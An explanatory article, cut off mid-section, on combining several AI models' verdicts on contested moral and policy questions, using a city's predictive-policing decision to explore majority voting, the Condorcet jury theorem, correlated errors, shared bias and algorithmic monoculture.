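# Combining the judgments of several AI systems on contested questions of value

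## What it means to ask several AI systems a question of value

Multi-model aggregation means putting the same question to several AI models and combining their answers into one result. Much of the research on it concerns questions with checkable answers, such as exam problems and medical diagnoses, where a second or third opinion can catch a mistake. Companies now offer it to the public for many kinds of decisions, some of which depend on what people value as well as on what is true.

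Suppose a city is considering predictive policing, software that uses past crime records to forecast where crimes are likely so that police can patrol there in advance. The mayor's office asks five AI models from different companies whether the city should adopt it. One answers yes and four answer no. The city may have learned that adoption would be a mistake, or only that four models with similar training lean the same way. Or the question may not have the kind of answer that a count could reveal.

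The five models form a panel, which is a group of AI models that receive the same question and whose answers someone then combines. A verdict is a single model's yes or no, and an aggregation rule is the procedure that combines the verdicts into one result. The mayor's office used majority vote, the most familiar rule, and got a no.

### Four ways to combine the answers

A vote counts the verdicts and returns the one with the most support. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of systems in which models argue with one another, lists majority vote as the final step in 46.4% of cases. Another 5.2% use a weighted vote, which gives more weight to models that are more confident or more consistent. Voting works only if different models can give the same answer. Chang and Chang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, consider it usually sufficient for tasks with five or fewer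 options but unreliable when there are many possible answers, as in a free-text diagnosis.

To average the models' answers, the mayor's office would have had to ask for numerical ratings, for example from 0 (firmly against) to 10 (firmly in favour). The one supporter might have given 10 and the four opponents 4 each. The average would then be 5.2, slightly in favour, even though the panel voted four to one against. Averaging takes into account how strongly each model leans, which a vote ignores, but it also lets one extreme rating outweigh several mild ones. Whether voting or averaging is the better way to treat moral opinions is itself partly a question of value.

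The third method uses a synthesizer, another model that reads the panel's answers and merges them into one. The AI search company Perplexity uses this method in Model Council, which it launched on 5 February 2026, according to Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust*. According to the technology news site CIOL, Model Council sends a user's question to three models at once, for instance Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. A separate synthesizer then reviews the three responses, resolves conflicts where it can and writes a single answer that shows where the models agree and where they differ. Users can also open each full response.

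Perplexity justifies the design by saying that every model has blind spots. One may miss context, while another may favour a particular perspective or fill a gap with a confident guess. According to the company, users can move faster when the three models agree and know to dig deeper when they don't, though whether people behave this way is an empirical question. The company suggests using the feature to check facts and research investments, but also to consider career moves and major purchases, so its suggested uses already extend well beyond questions with checkable answers.

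If two models give different dates for a law, the synthesizer can look for better evidence. More evidence may not help if one model gives priority to burglary victims and another to the residents whom extra police patrols would stop. The merged answer then has to rank the two concerns or report the disagreement. A feature in Microsoft's Copilot assistant stays closer to reporting. GPT and Claude agents each write a full report, and the user gets both, along with a summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what each contributes. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) describes a design in which one step analyses the models' answers, and the model that writes the final response works from that analysis without the original answers.

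In deliberation, the models read and answer one another's arguments before giving their final verdicts. Todorov, Müller and colleagues tried this in *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, using 1,000 moral dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Five models first voted privately and gave reasons. If they disagreed, every model saw all the votes and reasons. The models then spoke in random order, each free to keep or change its vote, until they were unanimous or had completed five rounds.

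Real systems mix these methods. Language Log's *LLM Council* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's description of his llm-council program. Several models answer, then review and rank one another's work, and a "Chairman" model writes the final response.

When tasks have right answers, researchers can measure which rule does better. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) found majority voting competitive with synthesizers on a set of yes/no questions. The best synthesizer method did better on two other sets, one from a mathematics competition and the other a broad exam, because it could use the models' written reasoning as well as their labels. Nobody has an answer key for the city's question. *Empirical Cumulative Distribution Function Clustering for LLM-based Agent System Analysis* (2026) cites the criticism that voting and synthesizing both eliminate the diversity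 of the original opinions, a loss that accuracy scores do not measure.

### Facts, values and mixtures of the two

A factual question is about how things are, and a normative question is about what is right, fair or best. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) give an example of each in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. Whether two drugs interact has a true answer regardless of what anyone thinks, but usually no one can settle objectively whether a policy is fair.

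Many practical questions are partly empirical and partly normative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of a parliament deciding whether to spend more on health. The right decision depends on empirical facts, such as what the money would achieve, and also on normative ones. The same is true of predictive policing. Evidence could, in principle, show whether the software reduces burglary and by how much, whether old arrest records send patrols back to neighbourhoods that the police already watch closely, and how many innocent people officers would stop. But it cannot settle how many extra stops of innocent people a given fall in burglary is worth, or whether one district may fairly carry most of the burden.

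A tally of verdicts combines answers given for different reasons. Of the four "no" answers, two might rest on doubt that the software works, one on the view that it works but is unfair, and one on an objection to the price. If the city later found good evidence that burglary was falling, that evidence would address only the first two.

The question is also contested. A contested normative question is one about what is right, fair or best on which informed people disagree because of their values. Many normative questions are not contested. Hardly anyone defends torture for amusement, for example. Many fierce disputes are about facts, such as why crime fell last year, and better data might end them. A rough test is to ask whether informed people would still disagree if everyone accepted the same facts. They very probably would about predictive policing software, since some would put safety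 first and others equal treatment.

Some of the disagreement may come from the wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a presidential election can be about who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and that the correct choice may differ between the two. "Should the city adopt it?" is ambiguous in the same way. One model may judge by total harm prevented, another by the rights of the people stopped, and a third by what residents would want. Counting their answers would then combine answers to different questions.

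Someone has to decide what kind of question a panel has been asked before deciding what to do with its answers. Sasahara and colleagues regard that as a governance decision and would not leave it to an AI system alone. They warn that a system handling millions of queries can hide legitimate disagreement if it treats a contested issue as settled.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The usual mathematical argument for trusting a majority goes back to the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet, who published it in 1785. It applies to a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing the correct answer, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority of an odd-numbered group is more likely to be correct the larger the group is, and the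 probability approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where more tosses make it more likely that most land on the correct side.

Three of the conditions matter most for AI panels: the voters must be competent (right more often than not), their votes must be independent, and a correct answer must exist. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists further assumptions in the original version, including that all voters are equally competent and that each chooses exactly one of two options.

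If five voters are each independently right 70% of the time, a majority of them is right about 84% of the time. Three particular voters are right and the other two wrong with probability 0.7³ × 0.3², or about 3.1%, and there are ten ways to pick the three, so exactly three are right 31% of the time. Exactly four are right 36% of the time, and all five 17%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one voter. In both cases, adding more voters widens the gap between the majority and a single voter.

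| Number of independent voters | Majority correct if each is right 70% of the time | Majority correct if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |
| 21 | 97% | 17% |

These figures apply before anyone has seen the panel's votes, but the mayor's office already knows that the panel split four to one for no. If each voter is right 70% of the time, each no vote multiplies the odds in favour of no by 0.7/0.3, and the single yes vote divides them by the same amount. If yes and no were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the five votes together bring the odds to (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, so the majority has about a 93% chance of being right. With voters who are right 40% of the time, the same split gives the majority a 23% chance of being right.

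The lone yes is not alarming in itself. Five independent voters who are each right 70% of the time all agree only about 17% of the time, and they split four to one, in either direction, about 39% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues make the broader point that as a panel of competent, independent advisers grows, visible disagreement becomes nearly certain even though the majority becomes more reliable.

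### What the theorem needs from the models

The tally cannot show whether the voters are competent. Voters who are right 30% of the time split four to one exactly as often as voters who are right 70% of the time, so Sasahara and colleagues call such a split "side-blind". On factual questions, researchers can estimate how often each model is right by testing it on similar questions with known answers. On a contested normative question, someone has to choose the reference answer, which is the one the study counts as correct. Todorov and colleagues used the preferences people had expressed in the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about such car dilemmas. They describe the resulting score as a comparative measure, not an absolute measure of moral quality. A model that scores well has matched the average respondent, but its answers may still be wrong.

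The voters also have to be reasonably similar in competence. If four voters are each right 60% of the time and a fifth is right 90% of the time, their majority is right about 79% of the time. A city that knew which model was the strong one would do better to ask only that model.

AI models can make the same errors even when they answer in parallel and cannot copy one another, as in Perplexity's Model Council. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters who never communicate still tend to err together if they share evidence, concepts or methods. AI models share much of all three through their training. Suppose that what they share is sound on five questions out of six, where each model is right 80% of the time, and misleading on the sixth, where each is right only 20% of the time. Each model is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right 79% of the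 time, compared with 84% if their errors were independent. When the five split four to one, the majority is right 82% of the time instead of 93%, and adding models cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 83%. The errors of actual panels may be even less independent. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones.

The assumptions of competence and independence also conflict. Dietrich (2008) showed that no single notion of probability justifies both at once. In the example above, the models' votes are independent within the five sound questions and within the misleading one. But on the misleading question each model is wrong far more often than right, so a larger panel makes a wrong majority more likely. If the shared material misleads on predictive policing, the models' good average record on other topics will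 not protect the city from a wrong answer.

The theorem also requires a correct answer that exists before the vote and does not depend on who votes or how. Many philosophers doubt that moral questions have such answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, a standard that a society has already constructed for itself would be enough, and the theorem does not presuppose moral facts that hold independently of all human opinion. The city could supply a standard by asking whether most residents would approve of the software if they knew how it worked. That question has a true answer, and a good panel might find it. But it is narrower than the question of whether the city should adopt the software, because a majority of residents can approve of something that is unfair to the rest.

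People who disagree about AI panels mostly disagree about these conditions. Some expect pooling to correct bias because they think the models are right more often than not and models from different companies err in different directions, so a vote cancels much of the error. Their critics answer that the models lean the same way for the same reasons, so the four noes may be little more evidence than one. Others object to the vote itself. They argue that if the dispute over predictive policing is about whose interests should come first, there may be no correct answer for the majority to find, however capable and independent the five models are.

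## The view that different models correct one another's biases

A city that asks a single AI model about predictive policing gets an answer that reflects one company's decisions, such as which texts to train on, whom to pay to rate the model's replies, and which complaints from politicians and customers to act on. Supporters of panels of models accept that such decisions shape every model, but they expect the rest of the panel to outvote a bias that only one model has.

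The city can benefit from a panel without knowing which model is biased. Suppose one of the four companies whose models answered no retrains its model overnight, for commercial or political reasons, and the model now favours the software. A city that relied on that model alone would get the opposite advice, while the panel would still vote no, by three to two. A model's default values are the priorities it shows when nobody instructs it to take a particular standpoint. In a panel of five, one company's default values decide the result only when the other four models split evenly.

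A panel can also reveal that a question is open. Someone who asks one model sees one confident answer and may never learn that another model would have given the opposite one. The consultancy BCG suggests that a system for evaluating a new corporate policy might combine several models and show the user all their outputs.

### Panels of AI judges

The practice grew out of a narrower problem with using AI models as graders. Developers often use one large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to grade the answers of others, and such a judge tends to favour its own answers. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed a "panel of LLM evaluators" instead. Three small models from Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI graded each answer separately, and the researchers combined the grades by majority vote or, for ratings from 1 to 5, by averaging them.

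On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 was the usual choice of judge at the time. On one set, agreement was 0.76 for the panel and 0.63 for GPT-4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its score to 0.73. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4.

The panel's effect on favouritism matters most here. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second among chatbots, although human voters had placed that version fourth. On one set of questions, every model that also served as a judge inflated its own score more than any other judge did. The gap between the panel's scores and the human scores varied less across models, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the single judge whose gap varied most.

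This kind of favouritism is unusually easy to outvote because each judge, such as GPT-3.5 or Claude, favours itself. The models' leanings on policing or taxation may not oppose one another in this way.

### Picking the correct solution

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested whether agreement among models can identify the correct solution to a problem. One model, Qwen3-235B, wrote 12 candidate solutions. Four models from different developers, including Qwen, then each attempted the problem once without seeing the candidates or one another's work. The method selected the candidate whose final answer matched the most answers from these four models.

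Liu compared this with two ways of choosing from the same 12 candidates. Self-consistency takes the most common answer, which is like polling one model 12 times. A single-model verifier scores each candidate from 0 to 10 and picks the one with the highest score. The last column below shows how often at least one candidate was correct, which is the best any method of choosing among them could do.

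| Test (number of problems) | Self-consistency | Single-model verifier | Panel | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics (30) | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics (30) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench, olympiad mathematics (674) | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics (500) | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
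| GSM8K, school mathematics (1,319) | 96.7% | 95.9% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| GPQA, graduate science (198) | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge (1,000) | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

The panel came first on all seven tests. Its 20-point lead over self-consistency on AIME 2024 is a difference of six problems out of 30, so its seven-point lead on 674 olympiad problems is stronger evidence. Its lead on GPQA was too small to rule out chance. When Liu had a different model write the candidates, the panel again beat self-consistency on most of the tests that left room for improvement, this time including GPQA.

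Liu attributes the gain to lower error correlation, the degree to which models are wrong on the same items. This correlation averaged 0.68 when one model answered repeatedly, 0.52 among models of different sizes from one family, and 0.47 among models from different developers. Errors were therefore less correlated among more varied models, but still far from independent.

To check whether the panel did better simply because it included more accurate models, Liu compared panels of distinct models with repeated answers from single models, keeping average accuracy the same. Diversity helped much more on AIME 2024, where the distinct models gained 12.5 to 16.7 points, than on AIME 2025 and GPQA, where the difference ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

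The form of the question also helped. A competition problem has one right answer and many wrong ones, so models that make different mistakes usually give different numbers, and two correct answers out of four can win the vote. On a yes/no question, all the models that err give the same wrong answer, so the majority answer is right only if most of the models are. The mayor's question is a yes/no question, so it lacks this advantage.

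Panels can still do well when there are few possible answers, if the individual models are good at the task. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether a product's description supports a stated attribute, such as its colour, by answering correct, incorrect or unknown. The researchers combined seven models from different providers with three differently worded prompts, which gave 21 judges for each of 12,726 products. The majority answer matched the final label 95.0% of the time, and no single judge did better. That figure somewhat overstates the panel's accuracy, because the researchers accepted a label without human review whenever the majority agreed with the one already attached. An expert who checked 400 of those cases overturned 3%. Three different models with one prompt each (91.8%) also did better than one model with three prompts (89.9%), which supports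 the advice to choose models from different makers.

### Estimating quantities

The idea of combining many guesses is older than AI. The statistician Francis Galton found that the crowd's combined guess in a 1906 contest to guess the weight of an ox was very close. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta, which used photographs to estimate people's weights, the weights of small objects and the prices of products. The median, or middle estimate, was closer to the truth than 68% of individual guesses on average. In one example, the OpenAI and Alibaba models tended to guess a person's weight too low and the Meta model too high, so the errors partly cancelled.

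Making each model's answers more random brought no significant benefit. The improvement came from using different models, and no single model was best on every task. Talebirad and colleagues also cite a 2024 forecasting study by Schoenegger and colleagues, in which the pooled forecasts of 12 models on 31 yes/no questions were statistically indistinguishable from those of 925 people.

Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight estimation tasks and pooled ten guesses from each model. Pooling helped most in estimating the cost of rebuilding the New York subway. Single guesses missed the reference figure of $450 billion by 110% on average, while the average of all 30 guesses missed it by 72%.

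Part of this result follows from arithmetic. The error of an average is never larger than the average of the individual errors, and it is smaller whenever some guesses are too high and others too low. If all the guesses miss in the same direction, averaging doesn't reduce the error. Brenne and Meske found this when they averaged 30 guesses from Claude alone about an online retailer's share price. All 30 were too low, and their average missed by 22.55%, the same as the average error of the individual guesses.

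So a fair test compares the panel with the models a user might otherwise have chosen. On five of the eight tasks, the best single model's averaged guesses beat the three-model pool, and in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* the best judge matched or beat the full panel. Supporters reply that users rarely know in advance which model will be best. This is somewhat persuasive for factual questions and more so for contested ones, where nobody can look up which model has the better record.

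### A split panel as a warning

On tasks with a reference answer, the size of the majority also helps predict whether the answer is right. All four of Liu's models agreed on 85% of MATH-500 problems, and they were right on 99.5% of those. On the science questions in GPQA, however, unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time. In the product study by Scarinci and colleagues, the expert agreed with all 100 of the unanimous verdicts checked, but accuracy fell to 65% on the few products for which no answer won half the votes.

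Disagreement among models can also show where people disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three human coders classify texts from 14 political science studies, for instance by whether a passage used moral rhetoric. Disagreement among the models, measured from 0 (all agree) to 0.5 (an even split), averaged about 0.08 on texts where the human coders were unanimous and about 0.24 where they were not.

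*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use such disagreements to improve the instructions given to models. Six models labelled remarks from tutoring sessions. Experts then labelled a selection of the cases on which the models disagreed and explained their reasons, and an AI model used those explanations to rewrite the labelling instructions. With the new instructions, the models matched expert labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% under instructions that experts had refined over six months.

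These are classification tasks, and disagreement over how to label a passage differs from disagreement over what a city should do. A split can also result from unclear instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the instructions for one task, agreement among the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the newer models also came closer to the humans. The city's four-to-one vote might likewise reflect an ambiguous question. Even then, the split would be a useful warning, because it would prompt the mayor's staff to recheck the question's wording.

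### From facts to values

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to moral judgment in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*. They argue that combining several models' opinions can "reduce the idiosyncratic errors of any one model". They use 42,501 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Each model rates how acceptable the conduct is, from 0 to 1, according to each of five moral theories.

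An algorithm then repeats two steps until its estimates stabilize. First, it estimates the probability that each act is acceptable, giving more weight to models that it currently treats as reliable. Second, it uses those probabilities to re-estimate how each model scores acceptable and unacceptable acts. A model counts as reliable if its scores fit the pattern that the models form together. Unlike Liu's mathematics tests, this procedure has no answer key that could show a lone model to be right, so a model that disagrees with the rest tends to lose influence whether or not its judgment is better supported.

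The general argument from facts to values needs four premises:

1. A model's verdict on a contested normative question depends partly on relevant considerations and partly on a lean that comes from its maker's data, training and circumstances.
2. Models from different makers recognise largely the same relevant considerations.
3. Their leans point in different directions and roughly balance.
4. The aggregation rule gives no single maker enough weight to decide the result alone, except when the others are evenly divided.

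If all four premises hold, the panel's result should reflect the relevant considerations more closely than a typical member's verdict does. A simple majority vote satisfies the premise about weight, and the premise about common considerations is plausible for models trained on much of the same public debate.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that the models' biases balance, and having different makers does not guarantee that. Suppose a fair rating of predictive policing is 5 out of 10. Models that rate it 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 average exactly 5. Models that rate it 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 also differ from one another, but they average 3.2, and if each had to vote yes or no, all five would vote no. Pooling removes the differences between the models but keeps any bias they share.

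The evidence that models lean in opposing directions is mixed. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites one study that found ChatGPT-4 and Claude liberal but Gemini centrist, and another that placed every model it tested left of centre. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that leading models clustered on the centre-left of the Swiss parliament. A supporter could respond by choosing models for their opposing leans rather than because different companies made them. Someone would then have to decide which leans should be represented and by how many models each.

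### Less arbitrary, even if not right

A more modest version of the view claims only that a panel is less arbitrary than a single model, not that it comes closer to a correct answer. Yuan and colleagues themselves say that social dilemmas rarely have objectively correct judgments and that people facing them often "seek reference, not truth". Whatever the right policing policy is, it seems wrong for a neighbourhood's policing to depend on which company won the city's software contract.

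Consulting a panel of models can make decisions more consistent. Suppose 80% of a large pool of models would answer no to a question. If two cities each consult one model at random, they get opposite answers 32% of the time. If each consults five at random and takes the majority answer, they get opposite answers only 11% of the time. The calculation doesn't assume that no is correct, so panels make the cities agree more often even if the question has no correct answer. If most of the pool is wrong, panels make the cities agree more often on a bad policy.

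The benefit shrinks as the pool becomes more evenly divided. If 60% of the models would answer no, two cities that each consult one model get opposite answers 48% of the time, and two cities that each consult a panel of five get opposite majorities 43% of the time. When the models are this closely divided, the majority verdict depends heavily on which five the city asks, and the mayor would learn more from seeing the individual answers and the reasons for them.

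## The view that agreement among models hides a shared bias

The single yes vote in the mayor's panel was a sign that the question was open. Critics of panels worry more about unanimous votes. If all five models had answered no, the question would have looked settled, even though models with similar training may agree only because they share a bias. The critics argue that agreement among similar models looks like stronger evidence than it is, and that a majority vote can turn a mild shared bias into a strong one.

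### Counting one opinion five times

Suppose that yes and no are equally likely to be correct beforehand, and that five independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, all say no. Calculated as for the four-to-one vote, the odds in favour of no are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, so the city can be about 99% confident. If the five are copies of one adviser, the last four verdicts add no information, and the city should be only 70% confident. The city sees five noes in either case, so if it mistakes the copies for independent advisers, it will put the risk of error at about one in 70 when it is three in ten.

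Actual models fall between these extremes. The table assumes that the five models behave as copies on some share of questions and independently on the rest.

| Share of questions on which the five act as copies | All five right | All five wrong | Justified confidence when all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 0.2% | 99% |
| One in ten | 22% | 3% | 87% |
| Half | 43% | 15% | 74% |
| All | 70% | 30% | 70% |

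Even a little copying makes shared errors much more common, because independent advisers are rarely all wrong on the same question. This happens on about one question in 400 when they are independent, but on about one in 30 if they act as copies of one another on just one question in ten.

Liu uses the term "shared-error floor" for the chance that every model gives the same wrong answer. No measure of agreement can detect these errors, because the models agree just as they would if they were all right. Shared errors are not rare. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote among 15 models scored below the best single one. Choosing models from different companies reduced error correlation only slightly in Liu's tests, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges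 from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company.

These calculations assume a correct answer, which a contested normative question may not have. The critics can make their argument without that assumption. A city that gets the answer "no" from five models may believe that five separate attempts to weigh safety against equal treatment came out the same way. But if the models learned their priorities from much the same texts and similar human raters, the five answers are closer to the result of a single attempt.

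### How a vote strengthens a shared lean

On questions where privacy conflicts with security and the arguments are evenly balanced, an adviser with no lean would favour privacy about half the time. If each of nine models favours privacy 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of the nine favours privacy about 73% of the time. With 21 such models the figure is 83%, and with 101 it is 98%.

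The Condorcet jury theorem shows that if independent voters each have the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority has a higher chance of being right than any one of them. The same arithmetic applies if each voter is more likely than not to favour privacy. A majority vote strengthens whatever tendency the voters share, whether towards the truth or towards one side of a dispute.

Independence therefore makes this problem worse. Nine copies of one model would favour privacy 60% of the time, as often as the original. Of the two problems the critics raise, misleading agreement is worst among copies, and amplification is worst among independent models with the same lean. The models in a real panel are partly correlated, so the panel is likely to have some of both problems.

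An average of numerical ratings keeps the shared lean at its original size. So does a published tally, which would show five or six of the nine models favouring privacy on a typical question. But if the city acts whenever the average rating exceeds 5 out of 10, the cut-off amplifies the lean much as a vote would.

Whether the amplification does harm depends on whether the lean is a bias, which the arithmetic cannot show. Perhaps the models favour privacy because the arguments for it are better. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that 21 models leaned the same way on two broad dimensions of values on which 15,000 people in five countries varied widely. This is good evidence that a panel can have a much narrower range of values than the public, though a narrower range is not necessarily wrong.

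### When everyone consults the same advisers

If hundreds of cities, employers and courts consult the same few models, a shared bias affects all their decisions at once. Researchers call it a monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar systems. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field contains the same crop.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm hires the highest-ranked candidate left, using the ranking from either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm ranks candidates more accurately than either human, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the two humans make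 independent mistakes.

A small example uses one of the ranking models they study. There are three candidates, and only one is outstanding. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the humans and 0.45 for the algorithm. As a result, a human ranks the outstanding candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 61% of the time. The table shows each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

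| Choice of the two firms | Firm using a human | Firm using the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Both use humans | 44.2% | – |
| One uses a human, the other the algorithm | 43.0% | 46.5% |
| Both use the algorithm | – | 43.9% |

Each firm gains by switching from human evaluators to the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both switch, each does slightly worse than when both used humans. If the algorithm underrates the outstanding candidate, both firms pass over that person, whereas a second human might have noticed the first one's mistake.

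The loss is small here, and it disappears if the algorithm is much better than the humans. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with a loss of about 4%, and describe a ranking model in which sharing the algorithm does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that, in a more general setting, firms choosing selfishly still achieve at least half of the best attainable total. This guarantee assumes that each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. It weakens as the sources become systematically biased, which is what critics of AI panels fear.

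Cities deciding about policing software don't compete for the same candidate, so this model fits them only loosely. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) describe a closer fit in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They mostly defend monoculture but consider its effect on experimentation perhaps the strongest objection. In their simplest version, people repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. If everyone shares one record, an early run of bad luck can stop anyone from trying the better option again. Groups with separate records each have their own chance to discover it. Similarly, if every city follows the same panel and rejects the software, no city will learn what effect it would have had. Hedden and Raghavan add that the problem shrinks if even a small fraction of people ignore the advice or have different preferences.

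### The same people losing everywhere

A shared system can also harm the same people repeatedly. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured this by dividing the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected by chance. If three employers each reject 20% of applicants independently, an applicant has a 0.8% chance of being rejected by all three. If 8% of applicants are in fact rejected by all three, the ratio is 10.

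The researchers trained simple models on US census records to predict, for example, whether someone had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same people's records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples. Their average error rates were nearly identical, so checking each model's accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. Results for large shared models were mixed. In tests on photographs, systems built on a shared model failed the same people less often than systems trained from scratch.

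More recently, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) had ten language models from different companies and institutes choose between pairs of artificial job applicants, both before and after post-training, the stage that turns a system that predicts text into a usable assistant. Before post-training, 5.6% of applicants were usually rejected by at least nine of the ten models. Afterwards, 17.3% were. If each model's preference were an independent coin toss, the figure would be about 1%.

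Most of the increase came from closer agreement about skills and qualifications, which may mean that the models became better at judging them. But post-training also moved eight of the ten models further against older applicants. Afterwards, all ten favoured younger applicants to some degree, and 20.1% of older applicants were rejected by nearly all the models, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. A vote among these ten makers' models would not have corrected the age bias, because none of them favoured older applicants.

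Hedden and Raghavan object that the number of jobs is roughly fixed. If every firm uses the same ranking, that may change who is unemployed, but not how many people are. They also doubt that monoculture makes the exclusion of a whole social group more likely. Their objection is convincing for jobs, but less so where the number of people who lose out isn't fixed. If every city adopts policing software on the same advice, the residents of heavily policed neighbourhoods are harmed in all of them. Hedden and Raghavan leave criminal justice to future work.

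### Feedback between models and people

A shared bias might also grow over time. People absorb opinions from models and express them in their writing, and developers then train new models on that writing and on users' ratings. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could entrench a set of beliefs and drive out the alternatives.

In one mathematical model, a group of people and one AI adviser try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes observations and also consults the AI, which forms its estimate partly from what everyone already believes. People treat the AI's estimate as separate evidence, although it contains their own earlier opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The AI then learns from the result, and people count the same opinions again in the next round, which repeats the false corroboration.

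The outcome depends on the number of people multiplied by two weights, the one the AI gives each person's opinion and the one each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's opinion as much as one's own. If the product is above 1, the group becomes confident in a false answer, and if it is below 1, the group approaches the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to bring the product above 1. The result assumes that nobody accounts for the feedback loop between the people and the AI. Qiu and colleagues note that fact-checking, for example, could pull the group back from a false answer.

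They also ran a simulation in which 100 AI-generated characters repeatedly consulted an AI adviser that had read all their opinions. On each of four controversial topics, the characters converged near one extreme. Since a language model played both the people and the adviser, the result is weak evidence of how humans would respond.

Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users comes from more than 800,000 ChatGPT conversations over a year. After each of three model updates, the trend in the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downwards. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and aren't certain why the drops occurred. Because they measured which concepts people brought up rather than which side they took, variety could have fallen without anyone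 changing their mind.

The evidence is better for parts of the loop than for the whole. Qiu and colleagues cite several experiments in which chatbots or AI writing suggestions changed people's opinions, and developers do train models on human text and ratings. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that writing on Reddit and in scientific papers is becoming more uniform, but people can write alike without sharing values. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a fixed bias in an AI that alters people's messages can grow as those people influence one another, which suggests that retraining may not be necessary. None of these studies followed a moral or political lean from a model to its users and back into a later model, so it is still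 a conjecture that the loop would entrench one.

User feedback could also make models differ more. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, cite an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude. They then trained pairs of identical models on artificial feedback, where one model's audience was 90% Democratic and the other's was 90% Republican. The paired models gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the type of model. In a smaller test, pooling the feedback largely removed the difference. The 90/10 split was deliberately extreme, but the study shows that the political direction of a model's feedback depends on who uses it. If audiences sort themselves politically, the models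 in future panels may vary more in their political leanings than today's.

### Several makers or one

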